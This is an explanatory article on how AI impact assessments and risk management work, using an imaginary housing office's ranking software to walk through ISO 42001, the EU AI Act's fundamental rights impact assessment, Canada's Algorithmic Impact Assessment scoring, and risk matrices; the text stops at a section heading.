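# Impact assessments and risk management for AI systems: how they are run and whether they are required

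## What an impact assessment is and how it differs from risk management

An AI impact assessment is a structured study of what an AI system could do to people. An organisation normally carries it out before starting to use the system. The organisation describes the system, works out whom it could harm and how badly, and records what will be done about each harm. AI risk management is the work of finding, rating and reducing such harms, and watching for new ones, for as long as the system is in use. Public agencies, banks, employers and software companies do both, sometimes because a law requires it and sometimes because a customer or their own policy does.

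AI systems help decide important everyday matters, such as who gets a benefit or a job interview. For example, an imaginary city housing office has far more applicants than flats. It wants to buy software that scores each application by how urgently the household needs a home, and its clerks will then work down the ranked list. Before the office signs the contract, someone should find out who might be ranked lower than they should be.

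### The two definitions and how they fit together

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the international standard for AI management that practitioners call 42001, defines an impact assessment as a "formal, documented process" in which an organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses the effects of its AI on individuals, groups and societies. Documentation lets other people check the assessment, which they cannot do with an unrecorded conversation. An organisation that only lists the harms has not completed the assessment, because the definition also requires it to address them.

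The usual definition of risk management is older and more general. ISO (2018), a set of guidelines for organisations of every kind, defines it as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk", and risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, so a housing office could manage its risks very competently while worrying mostly about lawsuits, its budget and local press coverage. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. This is closer to what most people mean by risk. An impact assessment also covers effects on people outside the organisation, who may have no contract with it and no say in what it buys.

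In 42001, the organisation can use the impact assessment in its risk process when it works out the consequences of each risk for itself, for individuals and for societies. Before that step, it sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Afterwards, it estimates the likelihood of each risk where it can, determines the level of risk, compares that level with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first. It then chooses controls, which are measures that change the risk. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls are applied.

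Suppose the housing office's assessment finds that when an applicant leaves the income box blank, the software fills in the city average, which overstates the income of people who work for cash. Risk management starts from that finding. The office rates the problem as likely and serious, tells clerks to check every blank-income application by hand, and has its director accept the risk that they will miss some. Someone then counts each month how many of those applications the clerks checked.

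The two kinds of work also differ in timing. The assessment produces a document that must be ready when the office decides whether to sign, while risk management is ongoing. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the text as it stood in July 2026, Article 9 of the AI Act requires a "continuous iterative process" throughout the life of a high-risk system (one that the law regulates more heavily because of its use).

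The line between impact assessment and risk management is blurry. A companion standard deals with impact assessments alone, and its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), lists changes that should make an organisation consider a new assessment: new uses or users, new data, a shift in performance, or a different legal or working environment. An assessment becomes outdated if nobody revisits it, but an organisation that revisits it every month is more or less doing risk management. NIST, the US standards agency, has matched the parts of a draft of that standard to its own risk management framework. It places the allocation of responsibilities and the approval process under "Govern", the function that covers an organisation's standing arrangements. An assessment therefore depends on arrangements that must be in place before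 it starts.

An impact also differs from a harm. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) compares assessments in human rights, data protection, public finance, privacy and the environment. It argues that assessors construct "impacts" as stand-ins for harms, because institutions need something they can name and measure before they can act. The housing office might track the gap in waiting times between cash workers and everybody else, while the harm is a family spending another winter in a damp room. If the office chooses its stand-in badly, it can close the measured gap while the family stays in that room.

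### Why providers and deployers know different things

Most systems of this sort involve two organisations, which the AI Act calls the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it in its own work. US laws usually call the provider a "developer". Here the software vendor is the provider and the housing office is the deployer. If the office's own programmers had written the software, the office would be both.

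The blank income box shows why the distinction matters. The vendor knows that the software replaces a blank with an average, but may not know who leaves the box blank in this city. The office knows that cash workers skip the question but has never seen the code, so either one could spend a long time reviewing what it knows and find nothing wrong.

Recital 93 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, states that risks can come from how people use a system as well as from its design. It describes deployers, who know the setting and the people in it, as best placed to spot dangers that developers did not foresee. Deployers also need information from providers. *Recital 72*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that they should be able to understand how a high-risk system works and evaluate it. That information comes mainly through the instructions for use, which the provider must supply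 and the deployer must follow, according to *Deployer obligations* by the Austrian regulator RTR.

A provider's duties under Article 9 cover only the risks it can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information, so even a conscientious provider will leave some risks unaddressed. For example, how much weight a clerk gives the system's score in daily work is largely for the deployer to manage, which is a good reason for the deployer to do its own assessment.

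### Audits, evaluations and conformity assessments

People use "audit" and "impact assessment" loosely, sometimes to mean the same thing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, reviewed the literature in *Examining the Black Box* and found that the two terms cover four activities: bias audits, regulatory inspections, assessments before use and studies of effects after use. Model evaluations and conformity assessments add to the confusion. The housing software makes it easier to tell these activities apart.

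An audit compares a thing with a stated criterion. ISO/IEC define it as a "systematic and independent process" for gathering evidence and judging how far the criteria are met. In a bias audit, which is a narrow kind, researchers might send the housing software pairs of applications that are identical except for the surname, and see whether the scores differ. They need only the software's inputs and outputs, not its code. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of Gender Shades, in which Buolamwini and Gebru ran photographs through three companies' facial analysis products and found that they misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women most often. But the office would learn nothing about disability or the income box from a clean result on surnames. A regulatory inspection is much broader. An inspector with legal powers would check the whole arrangement, including what the clerks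 do, against a criterion such as equality law, and would need the office's cooperation.

A model evaluation measures how well a model performs a set of tasks. The vendor might run the software on several thousand old applications that experienced caseworkers had already ranked, and count how often its rankings match theirs, overall and for each group of applicants. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must set metrics and thresholds in advance and test the system against them before release, so that nobody can change the standard after seeing the results. This testing is essential, but it does not show whether the caseworkers' rankings were fair.

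The EU's conformity assessment checks whether a product meets its legal requirements. For AI, it demonstrates whether a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements for such systems. If the housing software counts as high-risk, the check covers the vendor's risk management, data, technical documentation and logs, among other things. Because the assessment concerns the product and the vendor's intended purpose, the office can still do harm with software that passes, for instance by using the score alone to decide cases that the vendor meant a person to decide.

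The impact assessment can draw on all of these. The office would want the vendor's test results, any audit, and proof of conformity. Because test scores can't determine whether the office should use this system at all, for these applicants and with these clerks, or on what conditions, it would then have to judge that itself.

Studies that measure a system's effects after launch are also often called impact assessments, but they differ from assessments done before launch, which can only predict those effects. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving staff who screen child-welfare calls a risk score for each child. The Ada Lovelace Institute recounts that Stanford researchers later compared outcomes before and after the change. They found that accuracy improved moderately for cases that staff sent on for investigation and fell slightly for those they did not, with no large or consistent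 differences in these outcomes between racial or age groups. Other reviews of the tool reached conflicting conclusions.

### Where the idea came from

The model is environmental. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency that plans a major project must first write a statement of its likely effects on the "quality of the human environment", and must consider alternatives. The new element was the order of events: study first, in writing and where the public can see it, and decide afterwards. (Whether this protected the environment is a separate question.)

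Privacy impact assessments applied the same practice to information systems. In the United States, the E-Government Act of 2002 required federal agencies to write one before they build or buy technology that handles information about identifiable people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires both private companies and public bodies to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), depending on the level of risk. If the risk would stay high despite the planned safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it goes ahead.

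The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, wanted a more public process than the DPIA. It first outlined the idea in a post, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (AI Now Institute, 2018), as advice to a task force that New York City was about to set up. The full proposal, also called *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), followed in April and was addressed only to public agencies. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues objected that organisations do not share DPIAs with the public, and that DPIAs have no built-in review by outside researchers and no procedure for affected individuals to bring a challenge.

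In their process, the agency first publishes its definition of an "automated decision system". It then discloses each such system it has or wants, with its purpose, reach, rules for use and timetable. Next, it assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities affected, and sets out how outside researchers will get access once the system is running. The public comments on all this before the agency commits itself. If the agency leaves a system off the list or does the assessment badly, people can complain to an oversight body or go to court, and a successful challenge could stop the agency from using the system. The agency repeats the process, perhaps every two years, with a lighter update if little has changed.

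Much of Reisman and colleagues' argument is about which systems to assess. If an agency defines them too broadly, it will have to assess even spell-checkers. But the GDPR's definition of profiling covers the evaluation of individuals, so an agency that borrowed it would miss predictive policing tools that forecast crime by place. Reisman and colleagues also wanted to cover systems that agencies get for free. The data company Palantir had given its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council, and the mayor's office let the contract lapse after journalists reported on it. They also argued that agencies' contracts should require vendors to waive trade secrecy for any information that bears on accountability, such as test results.

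Canada's federal government made the idea a binding rule in 2019 with its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The senior official responsible for a programme must complete an online questionnaire about the system. The answers determine the system's risk level, and higher levels carry more duties. Watkins and colleagues call this a "checklist-style" assessment, and it is closer to filling in a form than to the public argument that AI Now had in mind.

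### The working parts

These schemes differ on who should take part and who may read the result, but the same components recur. Watkins and colleagues count ten across the five fields they studied, including a triggering event, a method, the assessors and some form of redress. The published international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers the process from timing and scope through analysis and approval to monitoring. For an AI system, the work consists of nine parts.

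1. A trigger, which is the rule that tells the office it must make an assessment. Some organisations use a short version of the form to decide whether a system needs the long one.
2. A description of the system: its purpose, its data, how it produces a score, where the office will use it, and what uses nobody intends.
3. The people it could affect and the harms they could suffer, including households that never touch the software and merely slide down the list.
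4. A rating of how likely and how severe each harm is.
5. Mitigation, meaning the measures that make a harm rarer or milder, like the manual check on blank incomes.
6. A decision by someone with the authority to refuse. If the office has already signed the contract, this part is mostly theatre.
7. Review by somebody who did not write the assessment.
8. Publication, in full or in summary, so that applicants and their advocates can see what the office expected to happen.
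9. Monitoring once the clerks start work, to see whether it did happen. If the vendor retrains the model or the office starts using the scores for evictions too, that is a new trigger, and the office goes back to the top of the list.

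## Identifying who could be affected and how

The first half of an assessment is mostly description. The housing office writes down what it is deciding, what the software contributes, who could be affected, and how they could be harmed. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advisory note for EU-funded researchers, also puts scoping and risk identification before risk analysis. The order matters because nobody will rate or reduce a harm that is missing from the list.

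The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a good guide to this work because the law specifies what it must contain. From 2 December 2027, public bodies and some private companies will have to complete one before they first use certain high-risk systems. Suppose the housing office has to complete one.

### What Article 27 requires

Under paragraph 1 of the EU AI Act's *Article 27*, the assessment has six elements:

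- (a) a description of the deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
- (b) the period over which the deployer intends to use the system, and how often;
- (c) the categories of people and groups that this use is likely to affect "in the specific context";
- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people and groups, taking into account the information that the provider must supply;
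- (e) how the deployer will put human oversight into practice, following the instructions for use;
- (f) what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

Some guides list the wrong number of elements. The legal text ends at point (f), but Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, lists seven elements, ending at point (g), because it counts the complaint mechanism separately.

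The relevant rights are those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including non-discrimination, protection of personal data, the rights of the child and the right to an effective remedy. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, wants assessments to reflect a "fundamental rights-based approach". An assessor can do that by going through the list and asking how the housing ranking could affect each right. For the right to an effective remedy, the assessor might ask whether a household in 3,000th place can find out why it is there, which a search for bias could easily miss.

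The six points leave out some things an assessor would want. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the version that the European Parliament introduced in June 2023 also required detailed mitigation plans and a description of the specific risks to marginalised or vulnerable people. In the final text, point (f) covers what happens after a harm occurs, so an office could answer it by describing a good complaints process without explaining how it will prevent harm. Point (e) partly fills this gap because human oversight can prevent some harms, but a sensible office would also record its other preventive measures.

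The European Commission published a draft of the official questionnaire on 16 November 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), and the EU's rights agency contributed to the draft. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers must do the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's obligations. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The Commission also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the draft on one of their systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool. Because the draft keeps to the six points, an office that answers them now will probably not have to start again.

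### Describing the decision

The imaginary office has 9,000 households on its waiting list and about 500 flats a year to give out. Until now its clerks have ranked applicants with a paper points scheme. The software would replace the points with a prediction of need. Its vendor trained it on ten years of old applications to predict which households would end up in a city shelter within six months.

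For point (a), the office could write that the system "supports staff in allocating homes fairly and efficiently". That may even be true, but a reader could not work out from it who decides anything. A useful answer is more like this:

> The software re-ranks the whole waiting list every night. When a flat becomes free, a clerk offers it to the highest-ranked household of the right size. The rank depends on a prediction of whether the household will enter a shelter within six months. Clerks can pass over a household if they record a reason. They read the files of the top 50 households, and nobody reads the rest.

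The office can see from this that its clerks exercise judgement over 50 households and that the software alone keeps the other 8,950 waiting. It can also see that "need" has been replaced by a different measure, the likelihood of entering a shelter.

The description also has to match the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets. Under the Act, the sources for that purpose include the instructions for use, the technical documentation and the sales material. If the vendor describes its product as an aid for caseworkers who read every file, the office's use does not match the intended purpose.

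For point (b), the office should state that the software will run every night for the two years of the contract and lead to about ten offers a week, rather than just answering "ongoing". Unlike a mistake in a one-off decision, a mistake in one household's file lowers its rank every night until somebody corrects it.

For point (e), the office should record what the clerk sees on the screen, how long the clerk has for each file, and what the clerk must do to disagree with the software, rather than give the stock evasion that "a human remains in the loop". If clerks have four minutes per file and must write a paragraph whenever they depart from the ranking, they will not do so often.

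These assessments can be long. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines the FRIA with the DPIA and runs to 64 pages. Users first describe the data, the processing, the AI system and everyone involved, then work out which assessments they need. The DPIA itself starts on page 20.

The amended Article 27 saves some of this effort by letting a deployer refer to its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) or copy the relevant parts into its fundamental rights impact assessment. This works well for describing the data but less well for identifying the people affected, because a DPIA starts from the personal data an organisation processes, and the office's ranking also affects people who have never given it any data.

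### Finding the people

"Housing applicants" is an accurate answer to point (c), but it leaves out almost all the detail. The office can give a better answer by following the decision from beginning to end and asking who is present at each step.

Software that ranks housing applicants can affect people who never fill in the application form. Some people give up on the form, perhaps because it is only online or only in one language. The software never ranks them and they don't appear in its logs, so testing the software won't identify them. Other people are covered by someone else's form, such as the applicant's children or a grandmother who needs a ground-floor flat.

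The clerks are the next group affected. The ranking replaces part of their judgement, and they will have to explain it at the counter to people who have waited six years.

Households that move down the ranking are also affected. Nobody can rise without pushing somebody else back, so even a clearly fair correction can set back a household whose own file has not changed. It can affect relatives too. If a family's wait grows by a year, the sister who has lent them her living room goes without it for another year.

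The applicants themselves need to be divided into groups. The office already knows that cash workers leave the income box blank. Recent arrivals have no previous address in the city. People who sleep at a friend's flat may not count as homeless on the form, and disabled people may have needs the form doesn't ask about. A tenants' association could probably identify several more groups in an afternoon's meeting.

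The office can't list everyone who might be affected, and Article 27 covers only those whom the use is "likely" to affect. A reasonable rule is to include a group if somebody can describe how the ranking would affect it. Under that rule, the office would include the sister with the full living room, but usually not "society" unless someone specifies the effect.

In similar cases, the article also lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. If a neighbouring city has assessed the same software, its analysis of the vendor's data may be reusable, but its list of affected people may not fit, because that city might have few people paid in cash or might offer a paper form.

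### From people to harms

Point (d) asks for specific risks of harm to the people just listed. "There is a risk of bias, which the vendor has minimised" does not tell anyone who would lose out, or why. Compare:

The software will probably give a low score to a woman who has left a violent partner and sleeps at her sister's flat, because past applicants in her position stayed with relatives and rarely entered a shelter. She could wait a year longer than under the points scheme. The vendor has tested accuracy by sex and nationality, but not by current living arrangements.

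Even perfectly accurate software could cause this harm, because it would correctly predict that she will not enter a shelter. The problem is the choice of what to predict, so the vendor's accuracy figures would not reveal it. The office found the problem by comparing its description of the system with its list of people.

It helps to go through the causes of other harms separately. The data may be wrong, as when the software fills a blank income box with the city average. The clerks may use the score in a way the vendor did not intend, for instance to close the files of households at the bottom. Someone may misuse the system on purpose. A clerk could look up a former partner's new address, or applicants could learn that mentioning a shelter raises their score. The software may also stop working when the old paper scheme is no longer available.

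For point (f), "applicants can contact us through the website" commits the office to nothing. A better answer gives people a route and the office a reason to act:

> Applicants can ask for a review at the counter, by phone or online. A caseworker who has not seen the score re-ranks the household within ten working days. If reviewers change more than one in ten rankings over a month, the director suspends the software and the office goes back to the points scheme.

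The director might well object to that last sentence, and it is much better to have the argument before the office signs the contract.

### What the forms have in common

The housing office has the law's six points to work from, but for years most organisations chose their own form of assessment. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) gathered 181 documents up to September 2021 and found 38 that explained how to assess an AI system. Of these 38, sixteen came from academic institutions, nine from public bodies, and the rest from civil society, companies, and standards and professional organisations.

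Most of the 38 impact assessments divide the work into steps and are built around a questionnaire or checklist. Many involve stakeholders, and most go on to mitigation measures. The consensus is that organisations should repeat the assessment as the system changes.

Their coverage of harms is much less even. Human rights come up most often, and bias, fairness and privacy are common too. Fewer documents discuss safety or security, and fewer still cover the environment. Effects on jobs appear only once or twice. Just one of the 38 distinguishes between short-, medium- and long-term risks. Stahl and colleagues also found no full agreement on content or structure, and little mention of any penalty for failing to do an assessment. (The sample predates the final AI Act, which does set penalties.)

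They also make a more basic objection, that most of the documents open with the benefits of AI and treat the assessment as a way of keeping those benefits while managing the downsides. Assessors who start there may never ask whether people would be better off without the system. The housing office can guard against this by including "keep the points scheme" as an option on the form and listing who would gain and lose from it.

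### Open and closed questions

The wording of the questions also affects the answers. Microsoft's template for its internal assessments, published in June 2022, consists mostly of open questions. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, describe its five parts. In the first, a development team sets out the system's purpose, features and stage of development. In the second, it fills in a table for each intended use, listing the benefits and harms to every stakeholder. The third part covers misuse, unsupported uses, known limitations and how failure would affect people. The fourth covers the training data, and the fifth covers the team's first ideas for mitigation.

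Canada's questionnaire and one from the US Chief Information Officers Council (a body of federal technology officials) use mostly closed questions, such as yes/no and multiple choice. These are quicker to answer, the answers are quicker to compare across systems, and a computer can turn them into a score.

The housing office can list the woman at her sister's flat in an open table, but only if somebody thinks of her. A closed question about children would make the office consider children even if nobody had thought of them. But once the office has ticked "yes", it has no reason to go further.

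### A classroom test of three templates

Johnson and Heidari tried all three templates in March 2023 on 38 students who were taking a university course on the ethics of AI and already knew some machine learning. In a single 80-minute online class, the students worked in teams of three or four, each playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. Every team assessed an imaginary product built on a realistic video chatbot. In half the cases the chatbot would conduct first-round job interviews, and in the other half it would act as any kind of conversation partner the user asked for. The students answered the same questions about risks before and after filling in their template.

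Half of the students changed their minds about which of seven values, such as fairness, safety or privacy, was most urgent for their product. Average concern about this kind of AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5, and 15 of the 19 students whose level of concern changed became more concerned. Average excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. The students also came to assign somewhat more responsibility to machine learning experts.

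Five students who used Microsoft's template listed stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and nobody else did. Several who used the US template worried about children. In both cases, the template had prompted them to consider that harm. Some students also raised concerns that no one had listed beforehand, such as job losses and whether anybody could audit the system. After using the templates, more students proposed ways to address a problem instead of only naming it.

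The numbers are small, and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. The rise in concern amounts to a net gain of one point for about 12 of the 38 students. No group discussed its product without a form, so discussion alone may account for some of the change. The stereotyping result is harder to explain that way, because all the teams had a discussion but only those with Microsoft's template raised stereotyping afterward. Students also lack the knowledge that a recruiter or a housing clerk would bring. The study measured what people thought of, not whether a product harms fewer people.

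One student wrote that the quality of a completed Microsoft form "depends heavily on the reliability and creativity" of the people filling it in. Others found that closed questions hid nuance, and several could not work out how Canada's form calculated its score. A student using the Canadian form noted that nothing in it had made the team consider which groups the product might harm most. Questions on accessibility have since been added to that form. Many students did not know enough about the product to answer. Real organisations have the same problem, because the best time to assess a system is early, when there is little to describe.

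Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, tried to design a better template with the people who would use it. They started from the AI Act, NIST's framework and the 42001 standard, and took the draft through five versions with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. Their template covers a specific use of a system, whereas many earlier ones concentrate on the model or algorithm and mention uses only briefly. The team then filled in the template for an app that helps people in meetings, and showed the result to 13 other practitioners and experts alongside a report with a more conventional structure.

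The reviewers found the new report more complete and broader in the effects it covered, and rated both reports highly adaptable to other uses. These results are encouraging, but they are professionals' judgements of a document, and Bogucka and colleagues did not check whether their template would catch more of the harms that later occur. Eight of the 13 reviewers also worked at the company that made the app, and a meeting assistant is a fairly easy test.

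### Systems whose uses are not fixed in advance

Everything so far depends on knowing what the system is for. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do thousands of jobs, each of which could affect different people and cause different harms. In the classroom study, students who assessed the open-ended chatbot found that parts of all three templates did not seem to apply. This complaint was especially common with Canada's form, which asks for the system's end use. These students' concern rose more on average than that of students assessing the interview product (0.47 against 0.16). One student in the chatbot group wrote that the issues would depend on which industry used the product, and that the form could not really capture them.

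Suppose the housing office replaces its ranking software with a general-purpose assistant for its clerks. One clerk uses it to translate letters. Another uses it to summarise medical notes, and one summary omits that an applicant uses a wheelchair. A third pastes in twenty applications and asks which family sounds most desperate, so the office is again using software to rank applicants, but this time without having chosen or assessed that use.

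AI agents make this even harder. An agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as sending messages or changing records, without asking a person at every step. If the office tells an agent to fill vacant flats quickly, the agent might email the top households, wait two days and then offer the flats to whoever replied. Each step looks harmless, but together they penalise people who rarely check their email. No one had the chance to assess that rule because no one wrote it.

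Microsoft's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) Template*, part of the company's toolkit for governing agents, is an attempt to adapt the FRIA to agents. It still gives a deadline of August 2026, which the EU has since postponed. The template begins with the agent's name and digital identifier, the provider, the deployer and the category of high-risk use. The identifier shows which agent the assessment covers. Choosing the category is difficult because the deployer must already know what the agent will do.

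The office can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding the permitted uses itself. It could assess the assistant for translation and for drafting letters, block or forbid everything else, and do a new assessment for any new task. For an agent, it could list the actions the agent may take and the records it may change, then look for harms from each action and from combinations of them. Limiting the uses gives up some of the flexibility that made the product attractive. It also depends on the clerks keeping to the list, which the office would have to check.

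General-purpose models could also help to write the assessment. Given the office's description of the ranking software, a current model would probably list dozens of harms within a minute, and might well raise the question of how blank boxes are handled. It would lack information about how many people in this city leave the income box blank, or how carefully a clerk reads the fortieth file of the day. In the classroom results, students picked up the harms that their template presented, and staff who start with a long generated list may likewise look no further. It is probably safer for staff to write their own list first and then see what the model adds.

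## Turning the answers into a risk level

The housing office has a list of people and a list of harms, but it still doesn't know how careful to be. Someone has to compare a year's extra wait for the woman at her sister's flat with a clerk looking up a former partner's address, and compare both with the problems in everything else the city is buying. Canada's federal government does this with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, in which every scored answer is worth a number of points. The total places the system in one of four levels, which determines what a department must do before using it. The rule requiring the questionnaire applies to federal departments, not city housing offices, but the government publishes the tool under an open licence, so our imaginary office can use it too.

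### How Canada's questionnaire produces a score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page of May 2026 describes a version with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. The Secretariat oversees the management of federal departments. The risk questions fall into six areas. The last column of the table below shows invented results for the housing software.

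| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Housing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **90** |

The weights are a matter of judgement. Kaye (2024) interviewed two of the officials who maintain the tool and reports in *AI Governance on the Ground* that the Secretariat sets each question's points by its importance relative to the others. The code is open and stores the weight as part of each answer. In an example from the Government of Canada's notes on the code, "Yes" is worth three points and "No" is worth none.

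The office then converts its score into a percentage. The Secretariat's page does not specify the total used, but the only maximum it gives for the raw score is 169, so 90 points should come to 53%. Systems scoring up to 25% are Level I (hardly any impact), those up to 50% are Level II (moderate), those up to 75% are Level III (high), and those above 75% are Level IV (very high).

If the tool rounds to the nearest whole percent, Level I ends at 43 points, Level II at 85 and Level III at 127. The housing software is in Level III, five points above the boundary with Level II.

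Mitigation can lower the score. The 41 mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, 10 for consultation and 67 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of those points gets 15% off its raw score, and a department that earns less gets nothing off. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, the housing office needs 62 points for the reduction, which would lower its score from 90 to 76.5, or 45%, and move the software from Level III to Level II.

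Because the deduction is all-or-nothing, going from 10 mitigation points to 61 changes nothing, and neither does going from 62 to 77. The deduction changes the level only for systems fairly close to a boundary. A system with a raw score between 86 and about 100 can drop from Level III to Level II, but one with 110 points stays in Level III however well the office manages it. The tool also does not match the mitigation to the risk. The office could earn points for protecting applicants' data and use them to lower the level of software whose main fault is which applicants it ranks last. The office could even score zero on consultation and still qualify for the deduction, because the other mitigation questions are worth more than 62 points.

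For example, Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), the department that handles federal employees' pay, assessed a prototype AI assistant that looks up rules and suggests next steps to staff working through a backlog of pay cases. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* gives a raw score of 54, a mitigation score of 37 and a current score of 46, which is the raw score after the 15% deduction (85% of 54 is 45.9). The system was rated Level II.

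PSPC used an earlier version of the tool, in which 37 mitigation points must have been at least 80% of the maximum, so the maximum was at most 46. Today 37 points would be 48% of the maximum and would earn no deduction. An older Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat page lists 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The tool has grown over time, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

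### What each level requires

The table summarises the main differences between the levels in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a proposed revision. The section numbers cited on the Secretariat's 2026 page differ from those in the proposal, so some details may have changed before the government adopted it.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
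|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also an individual explanation with every refusal | Same as II | Same as II |
| Outside expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects on different population groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | General | General | Recurring, with technical content | Recurring, with technical content |
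| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Some duties apply at every level, including legal advice before development, testing, monitoring and a way for people to challenge a decision.

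With 61 mitigation points, a clerk at the housing office must make the final decision about each flat, and the head of the office must approve the system. With 62, the software could allocate flats by itself, and a less senior manager could approve the system. A lot therefore depends on one answer to one question. Any scheme with levels has boundaries where a few points matter, but this boundary moves in response to the office's own account of its safeguards, and a human decision-maker is one of the more important safeguards.

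Once the level is set, carrying out the measures that it requires does not lower it. Only a new assessment can do that.

### Answers that nobody knows

The Secretariat also tells offices to choose the lowest-scoring option for any question they can't answer. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because an office that doesn't know whether it keeps an audit trail gets no points for one, but it is lenient for the risk questions. Suppose the vendor won't discuss its software's inner workings, so the office can't answer five questions that would have added four points each. Its raw score falls from 90 to 70, which is 41% of the maximum, and the software is rated Level II because the office knows less about it.

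The instruction has some merit. Departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when a lot is still undecided. If every gap counted as the worst possible answer, many half-designed systems would be placed in the top levels. Departments should complete it again before the system goes live, when they should know more.

Outside reviewers are the other protection. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers should begin by checking the answers against the available evidence and confirming the level. If they find discrepancies that call for an updated assessment, they should go no further until the department has dealt with them. This is a good rule, but review starts at Level II. If missing answers keep a system in Level I, no reviewer has to look at it. One published result shows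 what that can mean. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for software that sorts a backlog of benefit recalculations gives a raw score of 30 and Level I, and under the rules of the time the department needed no review, no analysis of effects on different groups and no public notice. (Nothing suggests that this department left questions unanswered.)

A careful office could fill in the form twice, once with the lowest options for everything it doesn't know and once with the highest. If both versions give Level II, the missing answers can be filled in later. If one gives Level II and the other Level III, someone should call the vendor to get them.

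### Likelihood, severity and the Council of Europe's method

Many organisations instead rate risks with a matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, often on scales from 1 to 5. The assessor multiplies the two numbers to rate each harm separately, whereas Canada's questionnaire rates the whole system. The matrix also has a separate score for likelihood, while the Canadian form mostly includes it in the wording. For example, the department says whether the impact on people's health "will likely be" small, moderate or worse.

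Multiplying the two numbers loses information, though. Suppose the housing office expects its letters to go out a few days late almost every week, and rates this risk 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity. It rates the risk of a clerk finding a former partner's new address 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity. Both risks score 5, but hardly anybody would think they deserve the same attention.

The numbers on the grid are only ranks. If "almost certain" means nine weeks in ten and "rare" means one week in a thousand, the first is 900 times as likely as the second, but the matrix counts it as only five times as likely. Severity is harder still to measure, because there is no obvious unit for working out how many late letters equal one violent man at the door. Defining each step on the scales makes ratings more consistent between assessors, but the product still depends on numbers that somebody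 chose.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, breaks severity into parts. Its HUDERIA method (short for the risk and impact assessment of AI systems from the point of view of human rights, democracy and the rule of law) rates a potential harm on four variables:

- scale, or how grave the harm is for the people who suffer it;
- scope, or how many people it reaches;
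- reversibility, or how far anyone can put them back where they were;
- probability.

The woman at her sister's flat is one of perhaps a few hundred people in similar arrangements. The harm to each of them is serious, quite probable and only partly reversible, since the office can give her a flat later but can't undo the year she waited. The leaked address affects one person and is improbable, but it could get her killed. Comparing these ratings shows the office that it needs to restrict who can look up addresses before the software goes live, however rare the abuse might be. To fix the first problem, the office needs to change what the software predicts.

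HUDERIA rates each possible harm on four variables, so an office that listed forty harms would need 160 ratings, and two assessors could disagree about many of them. A director choosing between three projects would still need a way to compare the results. Canada's questionnaire also asks about reversibility and duration, but it adds those answers to all the others, which gives the director a single number that doesn't show which answers produced it.

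### Whether harms to different rights add up

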